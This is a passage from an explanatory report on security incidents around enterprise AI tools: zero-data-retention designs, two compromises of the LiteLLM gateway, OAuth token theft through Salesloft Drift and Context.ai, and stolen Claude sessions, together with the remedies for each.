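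The two arrangements also cover fewer features than ZDR. OpenAI lists only Responses, Chat Completions and Decisions as eligible, and each has exceptions. Its embeddings endpoint, which ZDR covers, is not on the list. If the furniture shop received a notice, it would have to ask what happens to the text it sends to that endpoint for its policy search.

OpenAI can thus impose data retention on a single customer, as Anthropic did on every ZDR customer that wanted a Covered Model. Buyers could read Anthropic's rule before choosing a model. With OpenAI, they can read that the company reserves this right but cannot know whether it will use it.

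### Whether this is zero retention

Neither design is literally zero retention. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said of OpenAI's preview in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He thinks zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer.

The claim is much better supported if it means only that the provider keeps no prompts or answers. A provider that received a preservation order like the one OpenAI received in 2025 would have little to preserve beyond index entries, alerts and, in OpenAI's case, flagged images. Under Private Retention, however, OpenAI stores the encrypted text on its own infrastructure, and a court could presumably order the company to preserve it.

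However, the customer now stores conversations that ordinary ZDR did not require it to keep. Someone suing the customer could ask for them, and an attacker who broke into its cloud account could find up to a month of them. This adds little risk for the furniture shop, whose application already keeps the tickets, but more for a law firm that had deliberately kept no record of its prompts.

Businesses also find it harder to promise deletion. Convective reports that OpenAI's customers must not set their storage to delete the records before the 30 days end. If the woman with the double charge asked the shop to erase her data after three days, the shop would have to check whether it could delete her record early. Anthropic has not disclosed the length of its rolling window, according to Help Net Security. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that EFS customers store the data under their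 own retention policies. Monitoring can hardly work, though, if a customer deletes everything within an hour.

Both designs also add a connection to the agent stack, because the provider's software needs permission to use a storage account inside the customer's cloud. The customer has to limit and monitor that permission like any other. An attacker who compromised the monitoring software might expose records in many customers' accounts, depending on how each customer had set up its keys.

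Customers cannot easily verify that only software reads the text. Gogia considered the architecture entirely feasible and thought verification was the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes replacing policy promises with technical evidence. One method is remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outsider which program it is running. The talk lists software updates among the unsolved problems. Each update requires new proof because the earlier proof covers only the old version.

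### Who was still under the rule in December 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI's documentation describes it as a form of zero data retention (ZDR) for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. It is for eligible enterprise and API customers, not users on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

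EFS took longer. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic had deployed it to its first customers, and Pogorelec described it a day later as a public beta. It worked on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry still to come. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. Although the beta is described as public, companies have to apply for an eligibility check through Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, and access is not guaranteed.

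The earlier version of Anthropic's retention article applied the June rule to all organisations with ZDR. Since September, a temporary exception has allowed some of them to use Fable models with ZDR until they move to EFS. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible customers, and others can ask. The exception covers a customer's "own internal business applications", and Anthropic can change or withdraw it. An agent that answers the public may not count as internal, so the furniture shop would need a written answer.

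Willing's headline, that Anthropic had dropped the requirement, was therefore an overstatement. In November, 30-day retention was still the default for every Covered Model. It applied to commercial customers without ZDR, and to ZDR customers who had neither the temporary exception nor EFS but still chose to use the models. The temporary exception names only Fable, so it does not help partners using Mythos. Foundry customers without the exception could not yet use EFS, so they had to either accept retention in a separate subscription or stay with an older model.

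## LiteLLM, a model gateway compromised twice

Zero data retention limits what a model provider stores, but it does not protect the API keys customers use to reach the provider. Companies that use several providers often keep those keys in a gateway such as LiteLLM, an open-source program that many teams run on their own servers. Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM through its official channels in March 2026 and again in October.

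### What a gateway holds

LiteLLM gives applications one interface to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and locally run models, and adds spending limits and logs. Cornelißen argues in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) that this is why an AI stack's most valuable keys end up in LiteLLM.

The arrangement has security benefits too. Suppose the furniture shop has five applications that each use four providers. Without a gateway, its engineers might have to look after 20 copies of provider keys. With a gateway, they store four, and each application gets an internal key that works only at the gateway. But an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets all four provider keys and can read every prompt that passes through for as long as the access lasts.

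A thief can use a provider key to run models at the shop's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Depending on its permissions, the key may also give access to data the provider stores for the account, such as the file of old tickets the shop uploaded to OpenAI. A gateway can also leak secrets without an attacker. In March, LiteLLM disclosed a fault that could copy API keys into logs and traces.

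LiteLLM typically has 15 to 20 million installs a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Far fewer organisations use it, though the number is hard to estimate, because one company's build system may install the same package many times a day. Many of these organisations get LiteLLM indirectly, through other packages that depend on it. FutureSearch counted 2,337 such packages in *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of PyPI data.

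The cloud security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach from the internet (Shriki, 2026, *Off Guard*). Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key, which is in effect the administrator's password, or required no credentials. The scan could not cover gateways on private networks, where a careful company would put one.

### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

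The March compromise began in a different project, Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers use to check software for security problems. On 19 March, attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in automated builds on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The malicious scanner then searched for credentials in the build systems where it ran.

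LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a safety check. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reports that the company had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the build system accepted the poisoned one. Every build step ran in the same environment, where the credentials for publishing releases were stored as permanent values that any step could read.

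A scanner needs to read source code but doesn't need to publish anything. If LiteLLM had run the scan in a separate environment, the poisoned version of the scanner would have had access to little worth stealing.

On 24 March the attackers used a stolen PyPI token to upload version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They bypassed LiteLLM's release process, and neither version had a matching release on GitHub. The company found nothing malicious in its main source code.

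LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malicious code collected: environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. OSV's security advisory, *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), also lists command histories, cryptocurrency wallet keys and secrets held in Amazon's secret store. Companies commonly pass provider keys to a gateway as environment variables, so the malicious code would often have collected those keys too.

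Version 1.82.7 affected mainly people who ran the gateway server, but version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code whenever Python started, even to run an unrelated program.

OSV credits the report to Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch. He installed LiteLLM unintentionally when his code editor started an old MCP server that depended on it and accepted the newest version. A bug in the malware launched about 11,000 processes and froze his laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces his conversation with Claude Code, which at first attributed the crash to its own processes. McMahon and Claude Code identified the malware about half an hour after he forced the laptop to restart. The project he was working on was safe because its settings ruled out recent versions of LiteLLM.

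### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's analysis counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives an exposure of at least two hours. PyPI reported 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure is the best supported, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and McMahon's log contradicts the shorter accounts, including the one his own company published a day later. He downloaded a fresh copy of the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58, 33 minutes after the supposed quarantine.

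The log also fits PyPI's intervals. PyPI says the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. An upload at 10:39 would put that report at 11:58, when McMahon emailed PyPI. The quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later, at about 13:10.

An engineer who checked old records for only the first 40 minutes would have missed an install at noon. In its instructions, LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, a longer period than its headline figure.

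PyPI also used the download count to estimate what share of installs take the newest version by default. LiteLLM usually gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, about 46% of that number. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs had no fixed version.

### Why the official container image was safe in March

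A container image is a packaged copy of a program and the other software it needs. LiteLLM says customers who ran its official image escaped the March attack because the image pins its dependencies and does not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. If the furniture shop had restarted its gateway from that image at noon on 24 March, it would have run the same code as the day before. But the shop could have got the malware if one of its engineers had built an image that morning and installed LiteLLM in it without specifying a version.

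FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions. The largest group specified only a minimum version, so they accepted any later release.

Developers can close this gap with a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package in a build. But a lock file protects only the build it belongs to. If a developer publishes a library that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, people who install the library get the newest version, whatever the developer's lock file contains.

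Pinned dependencies kept the PyPI attack out of the official image, but the image's users were also lucky. According to Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's shared build environment also held the credentials for publishing container images. An attacker with those credentials could presumably have replaced the image itself, and pinning would not have prevented that.

### October 2026: a leaked key that nobody revoked

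By 30 March LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia lists isolated environments for scans and tests, a separate repository for releases, signed container images and release labels that nobody can move to another image. The company also adopted Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives a named automated workflow a short-lived token for uploads. The build system therefore holds no permanent PyPI token that could be stolen.

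The October attacker got in through a tool outside this process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a mistake in May. Jensen is LiteLLM's director of security, and Wang is one of its engineers.

On 27 May, LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool whose agents proposed changes to code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

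On 10 October, after 136 days, an attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and copied a GitHub access token from it. The platform needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no narrower limits, so it gave control of every repository. Like many of the OAuth grants that customers give to vendors, it worked without a further login check. The attacker used it to obtain two engineers' tokens and credentials for several internal systems, then searched those systems mainly for keys to model providers.

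Normally one authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and an account tied to a physical device in the office approves it. In the week of 19 October, the company temporarily let any two engineers start and approve a release so that it could release fixes more often.

On 21 October, the attacker tried and failed to get a change to the release repository approved, because LiteLLM had restricted who could approve changes, and then used the owner's token to turn the restriction off. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), this happened between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC. The altered pipeline took its source code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" (the genuine name has no hyphen). The attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the release and another stolen token to approve it.

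Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI by 11:40, and the container images followed at 11:46. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, about 1 hour 44 minutes after publication. The images stayed up until 14:20, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to its image registry.

This time, using the official image did not protect users. Several labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to the malicious image, so a server that fetched the "stable" version during those two and a half hours received it. LiteLLM says earlier versions were safe and enterprise customers on its private release were not affected.

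Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) describes malware that stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and AI provider keys. Cornelißen, citing an analysis by the security company SafeDep, adds that it copied provider keys directly from the gateway's database. Moving keys from environment variables into that database would therefore not have protected them.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. PyPI had quarantined the package nearly three hours earlier, but that did not protect people who had already installed it. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

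Researchers linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have since charged two men as alleged members. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

### Why the hardening and the signature failed

The changes after March made LiteLLM's publishing credentials much harder to steal. In October the attacker instead took over the account that set the rules for publishing.

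One of the new controls, the separate release repository, blocked the attacker's first attempt and forced them to do something more conspicuous. But LiteLLM let the organisation's owner switch the protection off, and the attacker had the owner's token. The rule requiring two engineers to take part failed because the attacker held two engineers' tokens. Fixed release labels didn't help because they protect old releases from replacement, and this attacker published a new one.

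The relaxed approval rule probably made little difference because, as Jensen and Wang point out, someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it anyway. If the office device had still been in place, the attacker might have had to make one more visible change to the settings.

After the March attack, FutureSearch reasonably argued that Trusted Publishing would have prevented it, because the attacker would have had to compromise the release workflow, not just a PyPI token. In October the attacker did compromise the workflow, and PyPI correctly identified the upload as coming from LiteLLM's own pipeline.

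The signature on the container image failed to protect users for the same reason. A digital signature proves that someone with access to a particular key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. LiteLLM had signed its images with one key since March and published the means to check them. In October its pipeline fetched malicious source code, built it and signed the result, so a user who checked the image would have found a valid signature.

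The signature therefore proved where the image was built, but not which source code went into it. Comparing a release with the public source code is a better way to check that. LiteLLM did this after March for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. It would have exposed the March versions, which had no matching release on GitHub, and probably the October version, whose code came from another repository. Few companies could make this comparison for every package they install.

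### Which link each remedy would have broken

The remedies act at different points, and some that would have stopped one attack would have been useless against the other.

| Remedy | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM pins the scanner it runs | Would have kept the poisoned scanner out, if pinned to exact code | No effect |
| Users pin LiteLLM | Protected users on earlier versions | Protected users on earlier versions |
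| Users wait three days before updating | Would have protected them | Would have protected them |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have left no token to steal | In place, but did not help |
| Keyless signing of images | No effect, because the attack went through PyPI | No effect, because the attacker controlled the pipeline |
| A GitHub token limited to one task | No effect | Would have kept the attacker out of the release repository |
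| Revoking exposed keys | Would have worked only before 24 March | Would have stopped the attack at its first step |

#### Pinning

Pinning works only if the pin refers to exact contents. The Trivy attackers moved existing version labels to malicious code, so a build pinned to one of those labels would have fetched the malware while appearing to use a fixed version. PyPI advises developers to refer to code by its commit identifier, which is derived from the contents and so cannot be moved to different code.

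Pinning a version also keeps its existing flaws. In March LiteLLM advised users to stay on a safe version "such as v1.82.6 or earlier" or move to a later verified release. It later disclosed a vulnerability in how the gateway checks API keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. If the shop had pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated, it would have avoided the malware but kept running a gateway with a known vulnerability.

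#### Delayed updates

PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, which means setting the installer to ignore any package newer than, for example, three days. Neither attack lasted three hours on PyPI, so a one-day delay would have been enough to avoid both.

The delay gives scanners time to examine a new package without running it on a company's servers, so discovering a bad release doesn't always require someone to install it first. McMahon found the March malware by becoming a victim, but Sonatype says its automated tools blocked those versions within seconds. Sonatype sells such tools, so it has an interest in the claim. A researcher reported the October release within half an hour.

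The greater drawback is that a company also waits for urgent fixes. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) warn in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to find the flaw before users have upgraded. LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry first and makes them public later. Users of the public version therefore wait for those fixes even if they install every update immediately.

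PyPI recommends pairing the delay with a scan for known vulnerabilities and letting security updates through immediately. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do this by default. The furniture shop would hold back routine LiteLLM releases for a few days but install one promptly when a security advisory names the version it runs.

#### Short-lived credentials

PyPI prefers Trusted Publishing, which uses short-lived tokens, because a thief can use a permanent token long after stealing it. If LiteLLM had used Trusted Publishing in March, the scanner would have found no permanent PyPI token in the build environment. LiteLLM would still have needed to separate the scan from the release, because malicious code in the release step might have requested a new token.

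A short-lived GitHub token would have given only limited protection in October. The attacker took the owner's token on 10 October and published the malware 11 days later, so a token that lasted one day would have expired by then. But the master key still worked, and the attacker could have gone back to the Agent Platform for a new token. Narrower permissions would have been more effective, because a token that could only propose changes to one repository could not have switched off the protection on another.

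#### Keyless signing

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and has used keyless signing since November. The build system gets a certificate that names the workflow that produced the release, so there is no permanent key that an attacker could copy and use to sign malware elsewhere.

This would not have stopped the October release. For a December version, Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) includes instructions to check that the certificate names the release workflow in a repository called "project-releaser", which is apparently the repository the attacker altered in October. Keyless signing would have given the malicious image a valid certificate naming the correct workflow.

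#### Revocation of leaked keys

If LiteLLM had revoked the master key in May, the published copy would not have worked in October. The staff overwrote the file instead, but anyone who had already copied the key could still use it. Jensen and Wang's post still links to the original version by its commit identifier, which suggests that it remained on GitHub after the staff overwrote the file.

LiteLLM's staff knew what they had to do, but nobody finished the job. Simply testing whether the platform still accepted the old key would have caught the mistake.

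Users of a compromised gateway face a longer version of the same task. Datadog Security Labs warns that removing the malicious package is not enough, and advises revoking every credential the affected system could reach, starting with those that can publish code or create infrastructure. The furniture shop would have to replace its four provider keys, the gateway's master key and the internal keys of its five applications. It would also have to replace any cloud or database credentials on the same server, which its engineers could do only if they knew which ones were there.

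## Salesloft Drift and Context.ai: stolen access tokens

When the furniture shop's administrator approved the connector to the customer database, the connector company received access tokens and stored them on its own servers. A thief who steals those tokens can read the shop's data without breaking into any system the shop runs. In August 2025, attackers did this to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. In early 2026, attackers did the same to an employee of Vercel, a cloud hosting company, who had signed up for an AI office tool.

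### How a grant outlasts the moment of consent

The user consents once, for example by logging in to Google with a password and a second factor and approving the scopes the app requests. The app then receives an access token, which usually works for about an hour, and a refresh token, which can stay valid for months or longer. Agarwal, writing for the security company Averlon, explains that Google ties both tokens to the app, which stores them on its own servers so that it can act for the user later.

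From then on, the app can get new access tokens without the user by presenting the refresh token and a secret that identifies the app. No login page appears, so Google doesn't ask for a password or a second factor. Someone who steals the refresh token and the app's secret from the same server can do what the app does.

Changing the password usually doesn't help either. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that these tokens survive password changes, often have broad scopes and are rarely reviewed after the first approval. A grant normally ends when someone revokes it at the service that issued it or when it expires under that service's rules. If the shop's administrator just stops using a connector, the connector company may still have working tokens years later.

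### Drift: one vendor with many customers' tokens

Drift belonged to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Drift's chat agent talked to visitors on a company's website and recorded the promising ones as leads in Salesforce, a widely used customer database, so each company had to give it access to its Salesforce account. Salesloft claimed more than 5,000 customers across its products, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

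Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded the contents of several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired, found that the attackers had also copied secrets from environment variables and used Salesloft's GitHub tokens to look for more. They may have used such secrets to move from GitHub to AWS, though Salesloft has not confirmed this. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account, and the published summary of Mandiant's investigation does not explain it either.

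Between 8 and 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce instances. They did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, because every request carried a valid token. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the queries. The attackers first counted each customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. One query then fetched names, email addresses and phone numbers for the 20 active users who had logged in most recently, and another fetched up to 10,000 support cases. The attackers deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained.

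Google said the attackers might have reached the data of more than 700 organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). That count includes only companies that had finished checking and chose to announce the result.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the theft began. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security observed, gave no sign that anyone had stolen the old tokens, so a customer could easily have taken the request for maintenance. Google published its report on 26 August.

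In that report, Google relied on Salesloft and first wrote that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, it confirmed that the attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration and had read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Krebs on Security lists Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services involved. The reported dates also changed, and Salesloft's final summary dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September.

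The type of credential determined how quickly a customer was safe. For OAuth connections, Salesloft changed the keys that identified its own app, which invalidated all the affected tokens at once. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which Salesloft could not revoke. Those customers had to revoke the keys themselves in the other services.

### Keys in support tickets

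Larsen and colleagues judge that the main purpose of the campaign was to harvest credentials. After exporting the data, the attackers searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse large datasets. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes this search as opportunistic, with the attackers looking for anything they could reuse elsewhere.

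Support cases are a good place to look for credentials, since people paste in whatever might explain their problem. Suppose an engineer at the furniture shop reports a fault to the company that hosts its vector database, and pastes a configuration file containing the shop's API key into the ticket. The database company keeps its tickets in Salesforce and has Drift on its website. The attackers export the ticket, find the key and use it to read the shop's stored complaints. The shop never used Drift or approved a grant for it, so a review of the shop's own connections would not have found Drift.

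Krebs on Security quotes Google's warning that the right credentials could also let the attackers into the systems of victims' clients and partners. Google observed the attackers searching for keys. The risk of one breach leading to others is well documented here, but Google's report does not give the number of keys that still worked or the number of further break-ins that followed.

A company can reduce that risk before any breach by searching its own records for credentials. Google told Drift's customers to search their Salesforce records for words such as "password" and "secret", and for "AKIA", the letters that begin a long-term AWS access key. It also recommended secret-scanning software such as TruffleHog. These searches find keys with a recognisable format much more reliably than a password that a customer typed mid-sentence. Someone then has to revoke any keys found, as with LiteLLM's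 leaked master key.

### Context.ai: one employee's "Allow All"

Context.ai is a small company that makes AI agents for businesses. In June 2025 it also released AI Office Suite, whose agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets for anyone who signed up. Users could let the agents act in their other applications by granting OAuth access, and Context.ai kept the resulting tokens in its own AWS environment.

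In March 2026 someone broke into that environment. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company detected and stopped the intrusion, hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the whole consumer product. Only in April, after Vercel supplied new information, did the company realise that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens as well. Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it, because Google decides whether to accept them.

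One of those tokens belonged to a Vercel employee. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have allowed an employee to grant such broad access to its Google Workspace. Context.ai has an interest in saying so, but nothing in Vercel's account of the incident contradicts it.

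According to Vercel's incident bulletin (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems where they could list and decrypt customers' environment variables. Vercel has not published exactly how the attacker got from one account to the next. Trend Micro suggests single sign-on, passwords found in email or files, or another connected tool as possible routes. Access to someone's mailbox is often enough to take over their other accounts, since many services send login codes and password-reset links by email.

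How the attack began is less certain. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) traces it to February, when Lumma infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Lumma is an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, login cookies and other credentials and sends them to criminals. The browser history showed that the employee had been looking for cheating scripts for the game Roblox, a common disguise for Lumma. Hudson Rock found no other infected Context.ai computer in its database and calls the link between the infection and the attack "highly probable".

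That is a reasonable inference from the timing and the credentials on the machine, which included Google Workspace logins. But Hudson Rock sells access to this kind of data, and it argues in the same post that acting on the data sooner would have prevented the breach. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin, although the 19 April statement does not mention malware.

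Published accounts of the timeline also changed. Trend Micro originally dated the intrusion to around June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. It also withdrew its description of the exposure as platform-wide, because the attacker could read variables only for teams whose access was compromised.

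Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers, then found a small number of additional accounts in a wider search of its logs. In the same search, it found other compromised accounts that appeared unrelated to the incident. Vercel closed the case on 16 October 2026, having found no tampering with the software packages it publishes.

Trend Micro cites a post by Vercel customer Andrey Zagoruiko, who said OpenAI told him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, that one of his API keys had leaked. He said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This single report does not prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then, but it is a good reason to take a provider's leaked-key alert seriously even when the cause is unclear.

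### Why the attacker could read Vercel's variables

Many of the environment variables customers store at Vercel are secrets, such as database passwords or model providers' keys. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables. If the furniture shop hosted its support application on Vercel, Vercel might hold its keys for the gateway, the vector database and the tracing service.

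At the time, Vercel customers could mark an environment variable as sensitive, and Vercel would then decrypt it only during builds, according to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*. Other variables stayed readable to people with access to the project. The sensitive setting was off by default, so a developer who saved a key without turning it on got the weaker protection.

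Trend Micro wrote that ordinary variables were not encrypted at rest (in storage). Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that Vercel encrypted all of them, in a quote published by SANS, a security training organisation. Rauch's version fits the other evidence better, since Vercel had already said so when it announced the feature, and the bulletin describes the attacker decrypting values. The difference mattered little to customers, because Vercel's systems decrypted ordinary variables for any account with the right permissions, and the attacker controlled such an account. Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk.

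Vercel said in April that it had no evidence the attacker had read the values of any sensitive variables. *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* (Paganini, 2026) quotes that early version of Vercel's bulletin.

Vercel then changed the default in stages. The first dashboard changes made the sensitive setting easier to find but, according to Trend Micro, still left it off by default. An April release of the command-line tool made new variables for live sites and previews sensitive unless the developer opted out, according to the release notes reproduced in NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*. Variables for development remained readable.

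By the end of August, Vercel had dropped the sensitive setting. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* describes how developers now choose between the two types whenever they add or edit a variable. People with access can read a saved Config value, but nobody can view a saved Secret, only replace it. Asking developers every time is better than relying on a setting they may never notice. But Vercel also retired a policy that let a team make every new variable sensitive, saying it also covered harmless configuration. A company that relied on that policy now depends on each developer to choose correctly.

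Older variables and automatically created ones need separate attention. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* explains that to switch a variable created by an integration to Secret, customers have to disconnect the integration, replace its credentials and reconnect it. An attacker who could change the customer's program could still make it print a Secret, because the program receives the value. Vercel removes secrets from build logs only if they have at least 32 characters, which excludes many passwords.

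Vercel also warned customers that deleting a project or even an account would not protect them unless they first replaced the exposed keys.

### A purchased integration and a personal sign-up

| | Drift | Context.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the access | Companies that had bought the product | An employee, for a tool the employer had not bought |
| What the vendor stored | Tokens for many companies' Salesforce, email and other accounts | Tokens for individual users' accounts |
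| What the attacker reached | Customer records and support cases | One employee's accounts, then Vercel's systems |
| Which further credentials were exposed | Keys that people had pasted into tickets | Keys that Vercel's customers had stored as variables |
| Reported scale | More than 700 potentially affected organisations | A limited number of Vercel customers, and possibly hundreds of Context.ai users |

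The Drift breach spread widely because one vendor held hundreds of companies' tokens. In the Context.ai case, the token opened one person's accounts, and the breach spread because that person worked for a company that stores keys for many others. How useful a grant is to a thief therefore depends partly on the user's employer, which a consent screen doesn't show.

Some victims could also have spotted the risk beforehand more easily than others. Drift's customers had a contract with Salesloft and could have asked how it stored tokens. Vercel could have found Context.ai by checking which apps were connected to its Google Workspace. Vercel's customers had no connection with Context.ai and couldn't see which apps Vercel's staff used, so they could only have limited what they stored at Vercel and marked it as sensitive.

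### Stolen Claude sessions

Thieves can also break into an account by stealing a login session instead of an OAuth token. In late August 2026, Anthropic warned some Claude users that criminals had used infostealer malware to copy their login sessions. When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a string that keeps the user signed in. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains that two-factor authentication protects the login but not the cookie, so the site treats anyone who presents a copy as already logged in.

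The thieves used the accounts to run Claude at the victims' expense. Anthropic refunded the charges and signed the affected users out, which made the stolen cookies useless. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) quotes the emailed notice, in which Anthropic told users it had also removed their saved payment cards.

For employers, the greater risk is to the company data those accounts can reach. Despertar Matinal's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026) reports that some hijacked accounts had standing access to corporate Gmail and Google Drive. An employee might have opened a Claude account with a personal card and connected it to a work mailbox. A thief with the stolen session can then ask Claude to search that mailbox. Anthropic's servers make the request with a valid token, so the thief never needs to see the token.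 The thieves could have reached corporate data this way, but the misuse described in Anthropic's notice was theft of paid usage, so these accounts should not be counted as corporate email breaches without further evidence.

Google Workspace administrators can revoke these grants, although the article's headline says no IT administrator can. Hudson Rock's instructions for the Context.ai case explain how to find a third-party app in Google's admin console and tell administrators to revoke its access. But an employer cannot manage a Claude account it doesn't own. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* describes a page for the account holder, who can see where they are logged in and end any session they don't recognise. The employer would probably also struggle to spot the theft in Google's records, since the thief's searches and the employee's would both come from Anthropic.

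Stolen login tokens are easy to find. Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined infostealer data that criminals had released for free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected computers and included 561 login tokens for Anthropic, of which 164 (29%) had not reached their expiry date, and 9,829 for Google, of which 9,213 (94%) had not. Okta did not test the tokens, so some may already have stopped working, but the difference suggests that a provider's choice of session length greatly affects how many stolen tokens a thief can use.

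Three more companies disclosed breaches that autumn: WorkOS, which supplies login features to other software companies; Northflank, a cloud hosting platform; and Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks and agents. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, connects them with the theft of AI access tokens and the use of AI-assisted hacking tools. Like Vercel, all three are attractive targets because their customers entrust them with credentials. That alone does not put them in the same class as Drift and Context.ai, where the attackers got in through grants that a vendor was storing.

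### Limiting what a stolen token can do

#### Narrower grants

Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Its subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its Drift account and all the integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts. Narrow access also limited the damage to Google Workspace customers, because the stolen email tokens opened only the accounts in each company that had been set up to work with Drift.

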